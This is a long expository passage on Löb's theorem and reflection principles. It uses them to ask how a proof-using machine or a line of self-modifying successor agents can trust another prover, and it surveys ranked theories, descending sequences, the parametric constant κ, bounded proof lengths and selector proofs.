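In the reflection rule, Prov refers to proofs that do not use the rule. If the prover also has the rule, its display shows M that A has a proof in PA with the rule. We can write this as Prov₁(A), and M's rule doesn't apply to it. The designers could add a second rule for Prov₁, but if the prover had both rules, M would need a third, and so on.

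It is tempting to replace all these rules with a single one that covers every proof, including proofs that use the rule itself. Harrison shows that this is impossible. Let Prov*(φ) mean that φ has a proof in a theory whose rules include "from Prov*(φ), infer φ", and suppose that Prov* meets D1, D2 and D3. Then:

- Anyone who has a proof of Prov*(φ) can add φ as one more line and so get a proof of φ. The theory can prove this fact, which is "if Prov*(Prov*(φ)), then Prov*(φ)".
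- This sentence has the form "if Prov*(ψ), then ψ", with Prov*(φ) for ψ. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves ψ, which is Prov*(φ).
- By the rule, the theory proves φ.

Since φ could be any sentence, the theory is inconsistent. The same problem arises in the chain of advisers, where "someone has proved it" counts as a proof, so everyone has a proof of every statement.

To show that the ordinary rule adds no theorems, we replace each use of it with a proof that does not use it. This argument fails for Prov* because the replacement may use the rule again, so the number of uses need not go down. The regress stops only if something gets smaller along the chain.

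### Counting the links

The designers can arrange this without giving M any new axioms or rules. M proves sentences to decide what it may do, so they can instead change which sentences allow it to act. In the simple version that Weaver considers, whenever proving A would allow M to perform an action, proving Prov(A) also allows it, as does proving Prov(Prov(A)), and so on. M never has to assert A. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound can see that the policy is safe, because soundness lets them remove one Prov at a time until only A is left.

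The policy also works when the prover displays a lemma that is only a step towards a decision. Suppose M has proved "if A, then the action is safe", and the prover displays A. By D1, M can prove that this conditional is provable. By D2, it can combine this with Prov(A) to get Prov(the action is safe), which allows it to act.

Now suppose some provers learn their results from other provers. Write Provⁿ(A) for A with Prov in front of it n times, and let each prover display n along with A to show that it has established Provⁿ(A).

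| Display | What the prover has established | What a machine that sees the display can conclude | Lowest number it may display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | A | Prov(A) | 1 |
| A, 1 | Prov(A) | Prov²(A) | 2 |
| A, 1584 | Prov¹⁵⁸⁴(A) | Prov¹⁵⁸⁵(A) | 1585 |

A prover that accepts A only because another prover displayed "A, 1584" can display A too, but its number must be at least 1585. The number falls by at least one at each link back along the chain. It cannot fall below 0, so after at most 1585 links some prover must have an actual proof of A. The mathematicians in the parable could not use this scheme, because none of them could say which number to attach to the theorem. Every prover in the chain uses PA, which is an advantage over a scheme in which each reasoner trusts only theories weaker than its own.

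### When the number is missing

The scheme works only if M knows n. If a prover displays A whenever it has established Provⁿ(A) for some n, but doesn't display n, M is again unable to rely on a machine that reasons just as it does. The prover is applying M's own standard for when A is good enough to act on, but M learns only that PA proves Provⁿ(A) for some n. Its list of conditions has a separate entry for each particular n and none for "some n or other".

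Adding the sentence S, "for some n, Provⁿ(A)", to the list would let M act on the results of provers that use Parikh's rule, because the logician Per Lindström showed that PA proves S equivalent to "A has a proof in PA with Parikh's rule". But a further prover might adopt the longer list itself, and its display would show only that PA proves S. M would then have Prov(S) but need S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if Prov(S), then S" only if it proves S, which it doesn't when A is 0 = 1. The designers could add Prov(S) to the list, then Prov(Prov(S)), and continue past any finite number of additions. Fallenstein suspected that ordinals would come in at this point.

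### A sentence that is true or provable

Another gap appears even when M works alone. Weaver credits Cameron Freer with suggesting the case in which M proves "A or Prov(A)". M may act if A holds, and also if Prov(A) holds, so it seems that M may act in any case. But in general M cannot derive A, Prov(A), or Provⁿ(A) for any larger n.

For example, let A be Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, A is true. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including A, so Prov(A) is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "A or Prov(A)". But by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove A. Since PA is sound, it does not prove Prov(A) either, because then A would have a proof. Likewise, it does not prove Prov(Prov(A)) or any later sentence on the list. M has proved that one of two conditions for acting holds, but it is still not allowed to act.

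The list also doesn't help M when M has proved "for every n, Prov(A(n))", as with the Goodstein sequences. Allowing M to act on Prov("for every n, A(n)") doesn't help either, because PA doesn't prove the general statement and so doesn't prove that the statement has a proof.

Weaver shows that M cannot safely ignore every "Prov" when it decides whether to act. Doing so would reduce "A or Prov(A)" to A, but it would also lead M to act on a falsehood. PA proves "if Prov(Con(PA)), then Prov(0 = 1)", which is a version of Gödel's second theorem. Without "Prov", this becomes "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which amounts to the claim that PA is inconsistent. Weaver concludes that the conditions for acting need a principled extension, and proposes one that uses a new predicate for what a reasoner is entitled to assert.

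## Ranked theories: reasoners that each trust another theory

So far M and the prover have used the same theory, but the display causes no trouble if M's theory is stronger. Let T(1) be PA together with the soundness schema for PA. If M uses T(1) and the prover uses PA, then "if Prov_PA(A), then A" is one of M's axioms, so M can infer A from the display. The axioms of T(1) are all true if PA is sound, so someone who already relies on PA's soundness takes on no new risk by using T(1).

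### Adding the schema again and again

By Löb's theorem, T(1) does not prove its own soundness schema. But we can add that schema to T(1) to get T(2), and continue to T(3) and beyond. With PA as T(0), T(ω) has all the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. T(ω+1) then adds the soundness schema for T(ω), and the process continues through the ordinals. Alan Turing began studying such progressions in 1939, and Feferman extended this work considerably in 1962.

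At an infinite stage, a computer can recognise the axioms only if it has a program that lists the earlier stages. Turing found that the choice of program strongly affects what the theory can prove. Call a sentence universal if it has the form "for every n, C(n)" and a computer can check C(n) for any given n. For any true universal sentence φ, there is a program that makes T(ω+1) prove φ, even if each stage adds only the consistency of the one before. The program lists T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on while checking C(n) for each n in turn. If it found a counterexample, it would list T(ω+1) itself as the next stage. This never happens, because φ is true. But T(ω+1) can prove that if φ were false, T(ω) would contain T(ω+1) and so prove its own consistency, which would make T(ω) inconsistent. Since T(ω+1) has the axiom that T(ω) is consistent, it proves φ.

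This doesn't help anyone find out whether φ is true, because they must already know φ to know that the program lists only the intended stages. According to *Iterating under Con(T)*, a post on a logicians' mailing list, an unnatural choice can produce a theory that proves every true universal sentence by stage ω·ω, or one whose axioms no computer can list.

Feferman used a stronger schema, which logicians call uniform reflection:

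for every n, if Prov(φ(n)), then φ(n).

A builder needs the uniform schema because it cannot know in advance which of many actions its successor will prove safe. From here on, T(1), T(2) and so on add this schema at each stage. The uniform schema matters for Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves that each instance of the theorem has a proof in PA, so T(1) proves the theorem itself.

### Equals and successors

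Each theory in the progression proves the soundness of the ones below it, but not its own. It can't prove the soundness of a higher one either, because the higher theory includes it. So a prover that M can trust cannot trust M in return.

Choosing different theories would not let M and the prover trust each other. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that Gödel's second theorem rules out loops of any length, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Suppose that M's theory and the prover's theory each prove the other consistent. Then M can reason, "If my theory were inconsistent, the prover's theory could verify the contradiction and so prove my theory inconsistent. It also proves my theory consistent, so it would be inconsistent itself. But the prover's theory is consistent, so mine must be too." M's theory has then proved its own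 consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

With successors, the ranks eventually run out. Fallenstein's 2012 blog post *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* illustrates this with a game. The player starts with one point. In each round, an opponent presents a new program to whoever is in control, who may stop and keep the score, self-destruct and lose it, or double it and hand control to the new program. The opponent will offer programs that self-destruct, programs that hand control to those programs, and so on. Doubling is only worthwhile if the new program is safe, meaning that no chain of handovers from it leads to self-destruction.

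Suppose agent n doubles when it finds a proof in T(n) that the new program is safe, and otherwise stops. Agent 7 doubles if the opponent offers agent 6, because T(7) proves that whatever T(6) proves safe is safe. If the opponent offers agent 7 a copy of itself, the same reasoning would need T(7) to prove its own soundness, so agent 7 stops. Even if the opponent offers agents 6, 5, 4 and so on, the sequence must eventually reach agent 0, which cannot approve another agent of this kind.

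Fallenstein and Soares describe the same limit for a program that rewrites itself. If it starts with T(7), it can justify only seven rewrites. Starting from an infinite rank gives the opponent or the programmer more choice, but the sequence of successors still ends, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, the first successor of agent ω can have any finite rank n, but at most n more steps can follow.

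The first reasoner could start at rank one billion. This seems a good solution for a line of successors with a known maximum length, and the early successors would lose very little that matters. But someone must still set a limit in advance, and the approach doesn't help two reasoners of the same rank trust each other.

### Trusting the next theory without end

If the theories could be numbered in the other direction, with each one proving the soundness of the next, the numbers would never run out. Let U(n) be PA plus the uniform schema for U(n+1). The diagonal lemma makes this definition possible, although it always refers to a later theory. But all of these theories are inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "for every n, U(n) is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. Then:

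- Each U(n) includes PA, so it proves that U(n+1) is inconsistent.
- From its own axioms, U(n) also proves that U(n+1) is consistent. So U(n) is inconsistent.
- This holds for every n, so X is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if Prov_PA(X), then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Every U(n) therefore proves both that the next theory is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

Marcello Herreshoff, the co-author of the 2013 paper on self-modifying programs, found a way to repair the definition. His condition on n involves ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let H(n) be PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ:

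if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if Prov_H(n+1)(φ(x)), then φ(x).

For any particular n, PA can check whether n codes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, the answer is always no, so H(n) proves the uniform schema for H(n+1). The argument against U(n) no longer works, because it needs PA to prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. For that, PA would have to prove that no n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which it cannot do.

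The proof that H(0) is consistent starts by supposing, within ZF, that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The extra axioms of H(n) then add nothing, so H(n) has the same theorems as PA. H(n−1) has the same theorems as T(1), H(n−2) the same as T(2), and so on up to H(0), which has the same theorems as T(n). ZF proves that every T(n) is consistent, so H(0) is consistent. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then H(0) is consistent, or equivalently, that if H(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

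The next step is argued outside ZF. If H(0) were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H(0) is too. The later theories in the sequence are then consistent by induction. If H(n+1) were inconsistent, H(n) could prove this, but H(n) also proves that H(n+1) is consistent, so H(n) would be inconsistent.

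### The price of Herreshoff's theories

H(0) is consistent, but it proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof adds Con(ZF) to every theory in the sequence. Con(ZF) means that no n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so it supplies the condition in Herreshoff's axioms for every n. H(n) + Con(ZF) therefore proves that H(n+1) is sound. Since Con(ZF) is an axiom of H(n) + Con(ZF), that theory also proves that H(n+1) does not refute Con(ZF), which means that H(n+1) + Con(ZF) is consistent. PA can prove that this holds for every n, and the argument against U(n) then shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. So every H(n) refutes Con(ZF).

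A reasoner that uses H(0) thus believes that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, although for any particular number it can prove that the number doesn't encode one. Its situation resembles that of a reasoner using PA⁺. It also expects the trust between successors to run out eventually, like an agent in the ordinary progression whose rank is finite but unknown.

This false belief can do harm even if the reasoner has no interest in set theory. Suppose that the program with the button uses H(n) at step n. H(n) proves that H(n+1) is sound, and the argument for waiting needs no more trust than that, so every program in the line waits. Each one can also prove that the waiting must end, at the latest when n codes a contradiction in ZF, but no n does, and the waiting never ends.

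Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that H(0) proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves that every A(n) has a proof in H(0). Weaver's argument refutes this claim by showing that no consistent theory of this kind has this property.

Visser (1988) had already built such a sequence in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, with each theory proving the uniform schema for the next. He contrasted it with Feferman's ascending progressions, which one can think of as the result of continued reflection over time. He wrote that each theory in a descending hierarchy presumes the soundness of the next, so the theories are "thoroughly ungrounded". The thesis advisers are ungrounded in the same way.

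### A sound sequence with less trust

At a workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence of theories with no false theorems. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines F(n) as PA plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then F(n+1) is consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent is nearly the same as the proof for Herreshoff's. Here it also shows that they are sound, because the only axiom that F(n) adds to PA states, under a condition, that F(n+1) is consistent, which is true.

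F(n) trusts F(n+1) only about universal sentences. Suppose F(n+1) proves "for every t, C(t)", but C(t) is false for some t. Then F(n+1) can also disprove the sentence by checking that t, so F(n+1) is inconsistent. F(n) can carry out this argument, and it also proves that F(n+1) is consistent, so it can accept any universal sentence that F(n+1) proves.

This is enough for a goal such as "the world is never destroyed", if a computer can in principle check whether the world has been destroyed by time t. It is not enough for "the button is pressed at some time", which is not a universal sentence. So a program that uses these theories cannot justify endless waiting by trusting its successors, whereas a program that uses Herreshoff's theories could.

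Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to programs that compare total rewards. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by a weight, and that the weights have a finite sum. "Action a does at least as well as action b" can then be written as a universal sentence, which states that for all times t and t′, the weighted rewards from a up to time t, plus all the weights after t, are at least the weighted rewards from b up to t′. If the weights, their sum and the rewards are rational numbers that a computer can calculate, the computer can check this inequality for any given t and t′.

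The theories get weaker along the sequence, since F(n) proves the consistency of F(n+1) and F(n+1) does not prove its own consistency, but they all include PA. Fallenstein observes that if their strength is measured by ordinals in the usual way, the ordinals never rise along the sequence and can fall only finitely often, so the theories eventually all have equal strength by this measure.

### Which endless sequences are possible

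The argument against U(n) proves half of a theorem that Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Solovay found independently. Suppose a program lists a sequence of theories that each include PA and have axioms a computer can list. If PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next, the theories cannot be consistent. The other half is that if PA does not have to prove this, there is such a sequence in which each theory proves the consistency of the next, and the theories can even be sound. The sequence F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on is an example.

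More demanding kinds of trust give different answers. Call a theory 2-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that C(x, y)", where a computer can check C. Every sound theory is 2-consistent. 1-consistency, which came up with the Goodstein sequences, amounts to the same condition for sentences of the form "for every x, C(x)".

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The result applies to theories that include elementary arithmetic, a small fragment of PA, and whose axioms a computer can list. Łełyk and Walsh note that the proof needs a slightly larger fragment with the standard definition of provability.

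For the proof, let D be the sentence "some program lists such a sequence". We reason in elementary arithmetic with D as an extra axiom:

- Take such a sequence V(0), V(1), V(2) and so on. Let E be the sentence "for every n from 1 on, V(n) proves that V(n+1) is 2-consistent". E is true, and it has the form "for every n there is a proof such that …".
- V(0) is 2-consistent, so V(0) + E is consistent.
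- V(0) proves that V(1) is 2-consistent. So V(0) + E proves D, because the sequence that starts from V(1) also has the required property.
- Since V(0) includes elementary arithmetic, elementary arithmetic + D is consistent.

Elementary arithmetic + D has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

The second step fails if the theories are only 1-consistent, because E is not a universal sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh construct an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the 1-consistency of the next. The nth theory states that a certain fragment of PA proves a false sentence by a proof with code p, and that one can start from elementary arithmetic and add 1-consistency p − n times. Within the theory, p − n is a finite number that falls by one from each theory to the next. But the fragment is sound, so no actual number is the code of such a proof,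 and p − n never reaches zero.

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list an endless sequence? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent, and PA proves that this holds throughout the sequence | Not if the theories are consistent |
| It is consistent | Yes, even if the theories are sound |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent | Not if the first theory is 2-consistent |
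| The whole uniform schema | Yes, but the first theory cannot be 2-consistent |

Herreshoff's sequence belongs in the last row. The uniform schema implies 2-consistency, so the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh would rule out his sequence if H(0) were 2-consistent. But H(0) is not even 1-consistent, since it proves that a search for a contradiction in ZF will succeed. Replacing ZF with another theory in the condition would not have made the sequence sound, because if a program lists the theories and each one proves the whole uniform schema for the next, some of their theorems must be false.

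Mathematicians then asked whether the ban on 2-consistency also applies to sequences that no program can list. Łełyk and Walsh show that some of these sequences are exempt, and that the answer depends on how the sequence is described in arithmetic. This probably matters little for successors, because a builder has to write its successor's program and so must be able to work out which theory the successor will use.

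For one stronger kind of trust, no sequence of theories that each trust the next can be endless, whether or not a program can list it. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and sentences of the form "for every set X, …" in which the rest quantifies only over numbers. They assume that each theory's theorems of this form are true and that each theory includes ACA₀, which has the same purely arithmetical theorems as PA. If each theory proves that the next one's theorems of this form are true, the sequence must end. So each such theory has an ordinal rank, its "reflection rank". For theories that include a somewhat stronger base, this rank equals the usual ordinal measure of strength. Pakhomov and Walsh later gave a simpler proof of this result in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021).

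### A number with no fixed value

In a 2012 blog post, Fallenstein tried to avoid the descent by giving all the agents in a line the same theory. Fallenstein called the idea parametric polymorphism, by analogy with programming languages in which one piece of code can work at many levels.

In the improved version, the language of arithmetic has an extra constant κ. It stands for a natural number, but no axiom determines which one. Let K be PA in this language plus the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

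for every x, if κ > 0 and Prov_K(φ(x)), then φ⁻(x),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. We can show by induction that the axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are trivially true.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything K proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose K proves φ(x). Then φ(x) is true when κ is n. But φ⁻(x), with n + 1 for κ, makes the same statement, so it is true too.

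Now return to the game. Call a program safe for n steps if none of the next n moves, starting with its own, can be self-destruction. The new agent searches a huge but fixed number of theorems of K. It doubles if it finds "the new program is safe for κ steps" among them, and otherwise stops. K can prove that this agent is itself safe for κ steps:

- If the agent hands control to a program p, then K proves "p is safe for κ steps".
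- By the new axiom, if κ > 0, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
- The agent's own move is never self-destruction. Its move and the κ − 1 moves after it make κ safe steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

This proof is short and doesn't require simulating the agent. So if the opponent offers the agent a copy of itself, the agent finds the proof and doubles. It also accepts a copy that searches more theorems.

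Suppose that agent A hands control to B, B to C, and C to D, all of this kind. Here is what A's proof about B amounts to for different values of κ:

| κ | B is safe for at least | Adding A's own move, A is safe for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 steps | 1 step |
| 2 | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 3 | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

B has the same proof about C, and C about D, all with the same κ. No agent has a lower rank than the one before, so the line of agents can continue forever. The agents can prove only that they are safe for κ steps, but an outsider can let κ be any number and so knows that A is safe for any number of steps.

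The axioms need the free variable x because an agent must reason about every program it might accept. An earlier version lacked x, and a commenter's question led Fallenstein to see that its proof failed. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* leaves open whether the idea is "just a hack" and whether it would work for an agent that maximises expected utility.

K proves no new theorems of ordinary arithmetic. If a sentence does not contain κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout any proof of it in K. The new axioms then become trivial, and the result is easy to turn into a proof in PA.

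No one knows how to use κ to solve M's problem either. Suppose M and the prover both use K. M learns from the display that K proves A, and can then use the new axiom to derive "if κ > 0, then A". M cannot prove κ > 0, since κ might be 0. In the agents' case, the successor's guarantee covers κ − 1 steps instead of κ, and the agent's own move makes up the missing step. A is a fixed arithmetical sentence with no number of steps in it, so M has no similar way to remove the condition κ > 0.

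The designers could let M act whenever it proves "if κ > k, then A" for some number k. This is safe because κ can stand for a number larger than k. If the prover displays A along with the k in its own result, M can derive "if κ > k + 1, then A" and act. But this is much like counting the links in a chain of provers, and it also fails if the prover doesn't display k.

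## A prover that reports its axioms or its proof length

In the approaches that use κ or chains of provers, M could act only if the display included a number as well as A. Displaying more information can also let M conclude A by an ordinary proof in PA, with no new axioms, rules or constants.

At one extreme, the prover displays the number n that codes its proof. PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A" for every particular n. This holds because if n codes a proof of A, PA proves A, and otherwise a calculation shows that n codes no such proof. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing this. But n is the proof in another form, so M has to work through all of it. The prover might instead list the axioms it used or give the length of its proof. Either would take far less space.

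### A list of axioms

Every PA proof uses only finitely many axioms, because it has finitely many lines. Suppose the display shows "proved: A" and a list W of twelve axioms. Write Prov_W(A) for "A has a proof from the axioms in W". M now knows Prov_W(A), and it can prove "if Prov_W(A), then A". Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, as Artemov recalls in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025). According to Gadsby, PA also proves the uniform soundness schema for each fragment.

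The argument is that the axioms in W are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so A is true. Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate for all arithmetical sentences, but PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity.

The complexity of a sentence is the number of alternating groups of "for every" and "there is" it contains. If it contains none, calculation settles whether it is true, so arithmetic has a formula Tr₀ that holds of exactly the true sentences of this kind. If ψ contains neither, "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is true exactly when Tr₀ holds of ψ(n) for some number n. This gives a formula Tr₁ with one more quantifier than Tr₀. Repeating the step gives Tr₂, Tr₃ and so on, which logicians call partial truth predicates. For every sentence φ of complexity at most n, PA proves "Trₙ(φ) if and only if φ". A sentence stating that Trₙ does not hold of it would be too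 complex for Trₙ to apply to, so the liar paradox does not arise.

M can now reason as follows:

- One can rewrite any proof of A from W so that every formula in it is part of A or of an axiom in W. Gentzen proved this in 1935, and PA can prove it too. So some fixed n is at least the complexity of every line.
- PA proves each axiom in W, so it proves that Trₙ holds of each of them.
- The rules of logic preserve truth in the sense of Trₙ.
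- By induction on the number of lines, Trₙ holds of every line, including A.
- So A.

Gentzen's rewriting can make a proof so much longer that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the increase, as Pudlák explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). This doesn't matter here, because M only has to prove that the rewritten proof exists. The length of M's argument depends on W and A, not on the length of the prover's proof.

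A longer list may need a larger n, and so another truth predicate and another induction axiom for a formula containing it. A single PA proof can use only finitely many such axioms. Löb's theorem confirms that no other PA proof could cover all the lists. Every PA proof uses some finite list, so "for every finite list W of PA's axioms, if Prov_W(A), then A" amounts to "if Prov(A), then A". PA does prove that, for every such list, it has a proof of "if Prov_W(A), then A", but M needs the sentence itself, not just the statement that it is provable.

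The method works only because PA has infinitely many axioms. In a theory with finitely many, the prover could list them all, and M would learn nothing from the list.

The lists of axioms, which the thesis advisers could not have supplied, also grow along a chain of provers. By Löb's theorem, a general argument for the soundness of W needs an axiom outside W, so if M passes A on to another machine, it has to add this axiom to its own list.

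If the designers fix the list before the prover starts, M can even prove in advance that it may believe the display about the unsettled lemma B, whether "B" or "not B" appears. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the prover now uses a weaker theory than M does. As with the ranked theories, the drawback is that there may be lemmas that M could prove and the prover could not.

### A limit on length

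Now suppose the display reads "proved: A, in at most N symbols". Prov(A, N) means "A has a PA proof with at most N symbols". Counting symbols is better than counting lines, since a single line might be too long for any computer to store.

For each particular N, PA proves "if Prov(A, N), then A". As with G, a proof in PA can go through every string of at most N symbols, which either turns up a proof of A or refutes Prov(A, N). But this is infeasible unless N is tiny.

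Partial truth predicates give a much shorter proof. A proof with at most N symbols contains only formulas with at most N symbols, so one truth predicate covers every line, and M doesn't need Gentzen's rewriting.

The length this proof needs is easiest to understand when A is 0 = 1. The conditional then amounts to "0 = 1 has no PA proof with at most N symbols", written Con(N). In 1979 Friedman showed that every PA proof of Con(N) has at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. Buss (2021) sketches the argument in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, using a sentence like G. As before, a short proof of the sentence would lead to a moderately longer proof of a contradiction. So Con(N) implies the sentence when N is moderately larger than the length that counts as short. If Con(N) had too short a proof, the sentence would also have a short proof, which it does not.

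Friedman asked whether Con(N) has proofs whose length is at most some fixed power of N. Pavel Pudlák showed that it does, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). In 1987 he raised the lower bound to a multiple of N/(log N)² and reduced the upper bound to a multiple of N, using a proof system with a convenient extra rule. He states the linear upper bound only for theories with finitely many axioms and gives a power of N as the upper bound for PA, while Buss gives the linear bound for the usual theories of arithmetic.

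The method that derived Löb's theorem from Gödel's also extends the upper bound to other sentences. PA + not-A proves its own bounded consistency with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in N. A PA proof of A with N symbols would give a slightly longer proof of a contradiction in PA + not-A, so PA + not-A proves that A has no such proof. PA therefore proves "if Prov(A, N), then A".

### A proof of one million symbols

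Let N be one million, and suppose that proofs use an alphabet of twenty symbols. M has several ways to get from the display to A:

| What M does | Symbols it must read or write |
|---|---|
| Checks every string of at most N symbols | More than 10^1,301,030 |
| Asks for the proof and reads it | At most 1,000,000 |
| Proves soundness up to N by a method that works for any A | At least a multiple of 2,500; a multiple of 1,000,000 is enough if the linear bound applies |
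| Uses T(1) instead of PA | About 20, plus a fixed number |

The theorems don't specify the constant multiples, so the third row gives only a rough idea. The figure of 2,500 is N/(log₂ N)². The lower bound applies because a method that works for any A also works for 0 = 1. No known method comes close to this bound, so for a single report M might as well read the proof.

The proof in the last row is so short because T(1) already has the soundness schema for PA, and M only has to write down N, which has twenty binary digits. If PA proved its own consistency, it could prove Con(N) just as briefly, which would contradict Friedman's lower bound. Pudlák points out that this gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem.

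A limit on length doesn't help with astronomically long proofs. On a logicians' mailing list, Timothy Chow asked about the statement that 0 = 1 has no PA proof shorter than 2^1000 symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied that Pudlák's lower bound implies that any PA proof of this statement has at least some multiple of 2^980 symbols.

M's proofs probably have to be even longer if the prover's theory is stronger than M's. Suppose the prover's theory proves M's theory consistent, and M wants to prove that the prover's theory has no contradiction of length up to N. Pudlák conjectures that the length of M's proof then grows faster than any power of N. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that, if so, someone who doubts PA but accepts some weaker system could use a proof in that system to rule out only contradictions much shorter than the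 proof. The conjecture will be hard to prove, since it implies P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

### One proof for many reports

If M expects many reports, it does better to prove once that every sentence with a PA proof of at most one million symbols is true under a suitable partial truth predicate. When a display reports A, M applies this result to A, then uses the clauses that define the predicate to get from "A is true" to A. This last step depends mainly on the length of A, which may be a hundred symbols even if its proof has a million.

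Pudlák works out the details for claims that a short calculation could confirm, given the right starting number. A single sentence states soundness for all such claims with proofs up to a given length. If that length is somewhat greater than N, a computer can use the sentence to derive the soundness statement for any particular claim of this kind, covering proofs of length up to N. The derivation takes time that is at most a power of the number of digits in N.

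Suppose M receives a thousand reports, each backed by a proof of a million symbols. Reading all the proofs means reading a billion symbols. If the general proof is fifty million symbols long, relying on it reduces M's reading after about fifty reports. If its length is the square of N, which is a trillion, that takes about a million reports. The general proof can therefore reduce M's reading in principle, but the reduction depends on constants and exponents that nobody has worked out for a practical system. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, comes to assign high probability to such bounded consistency statements without first needing their proofs.

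### Löb's theorem with limited search

The general proof still covers only one value of N. For a fixed A, a single proof that covered every N would be a proof of "if Prov(A) then A", so Löb's theorem applies. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extends the theorem to claims that change with the limit on the search:

Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

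How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols T needs to verify a proof of a given length. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length in a well-designed system. In that case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly proportional to the number of digits in k.

The proof follows the twelve lines of Löb's, but keeps track of proof lengths. In place of L it uses a formula L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows faster than the logarithm of k but more slowly than f. As before, the assumption about p leads to a proof of L(k), this time for all large k at once. A proof for a particular k needs one more line, which substitutes that k and adds about as many symbols as k has digits. For large k the resulting proof fits within g(k) symbols, so p(k) follows.

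Suppose designers want to build machines with every search limit k, and let p(k) be "the machine with limit k never deletes its log". They want one proof, covering every k, that if the machine with limit k finds a proof of p(k) within its limit, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, they can have this only if their theory already proves p(k) for all large k, without any search by the machines. Limiting the search therefore doesn't make general self-trust possible. The theorem doesn't affect M's separate proofs for separate values of N, because those proofs get longer as N grows.

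The theorem can also be used to show that programs will cooperate. Consider two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof with at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Let p(k) be the statement that the copies cooperate. The code guarantees that p(k) is true if it has a short enough proof, so by the theorem the copies cooperate for all large k. This happens even though neither search seems able to succeed before the other. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one. The conditional holds here because finding the proof makes the programs cooperate, whereas finding a proof of an arithmetical sentence such as A doesn't make it true.

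### Consistency as a series of claims

A program can take any N and write out a PA proof of "if Prov(A, N), then A", and PA proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that such a program, together with a proof that it works, should count as a proof of the whole series of statements. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof.

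On this view, the consistency of PA is a series of claims, one for each derivation: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. Artemov attributes this reading to David Hilbert, whose programme for securing mathematics called for consistency proofs. Given a derivation D, Artemov's program finds an n at least as large as the complexity of every formula in D. It then writes a PA proof that Trₙ holds of every line of D but not of 0 = 1, so D cannot end in 0 = 1. PA proves that the program works for every D.

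This does not contradict Gödel's second theorem, which is about the single sentence Con(PA). Artemov agrees that PA does not prove that sentence. The disagreement is over whether the series or the sentence expresses consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov argues that Con(PA) is too strong, because in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms, "for every x" also covers extra elements that code no real derivation. But every universal sentence of arithmetic also covers the extra elements in those structures, and mathematicians don't usually conclude that such sentences fail to express what they seem to.

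Artemov's better argument is that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. Complete induction lets one assume, when proving that a number has a property, that all smaller numbers have it. Textbooks prove this principle by a recipe that gives a separate PA proof for each formula, and nobody concludes that PA fails to prove it. But a recipe is the best one can do for complete induction, because no single PA sentence covers all the formulas, whereas a single PA sentence can express consistency.

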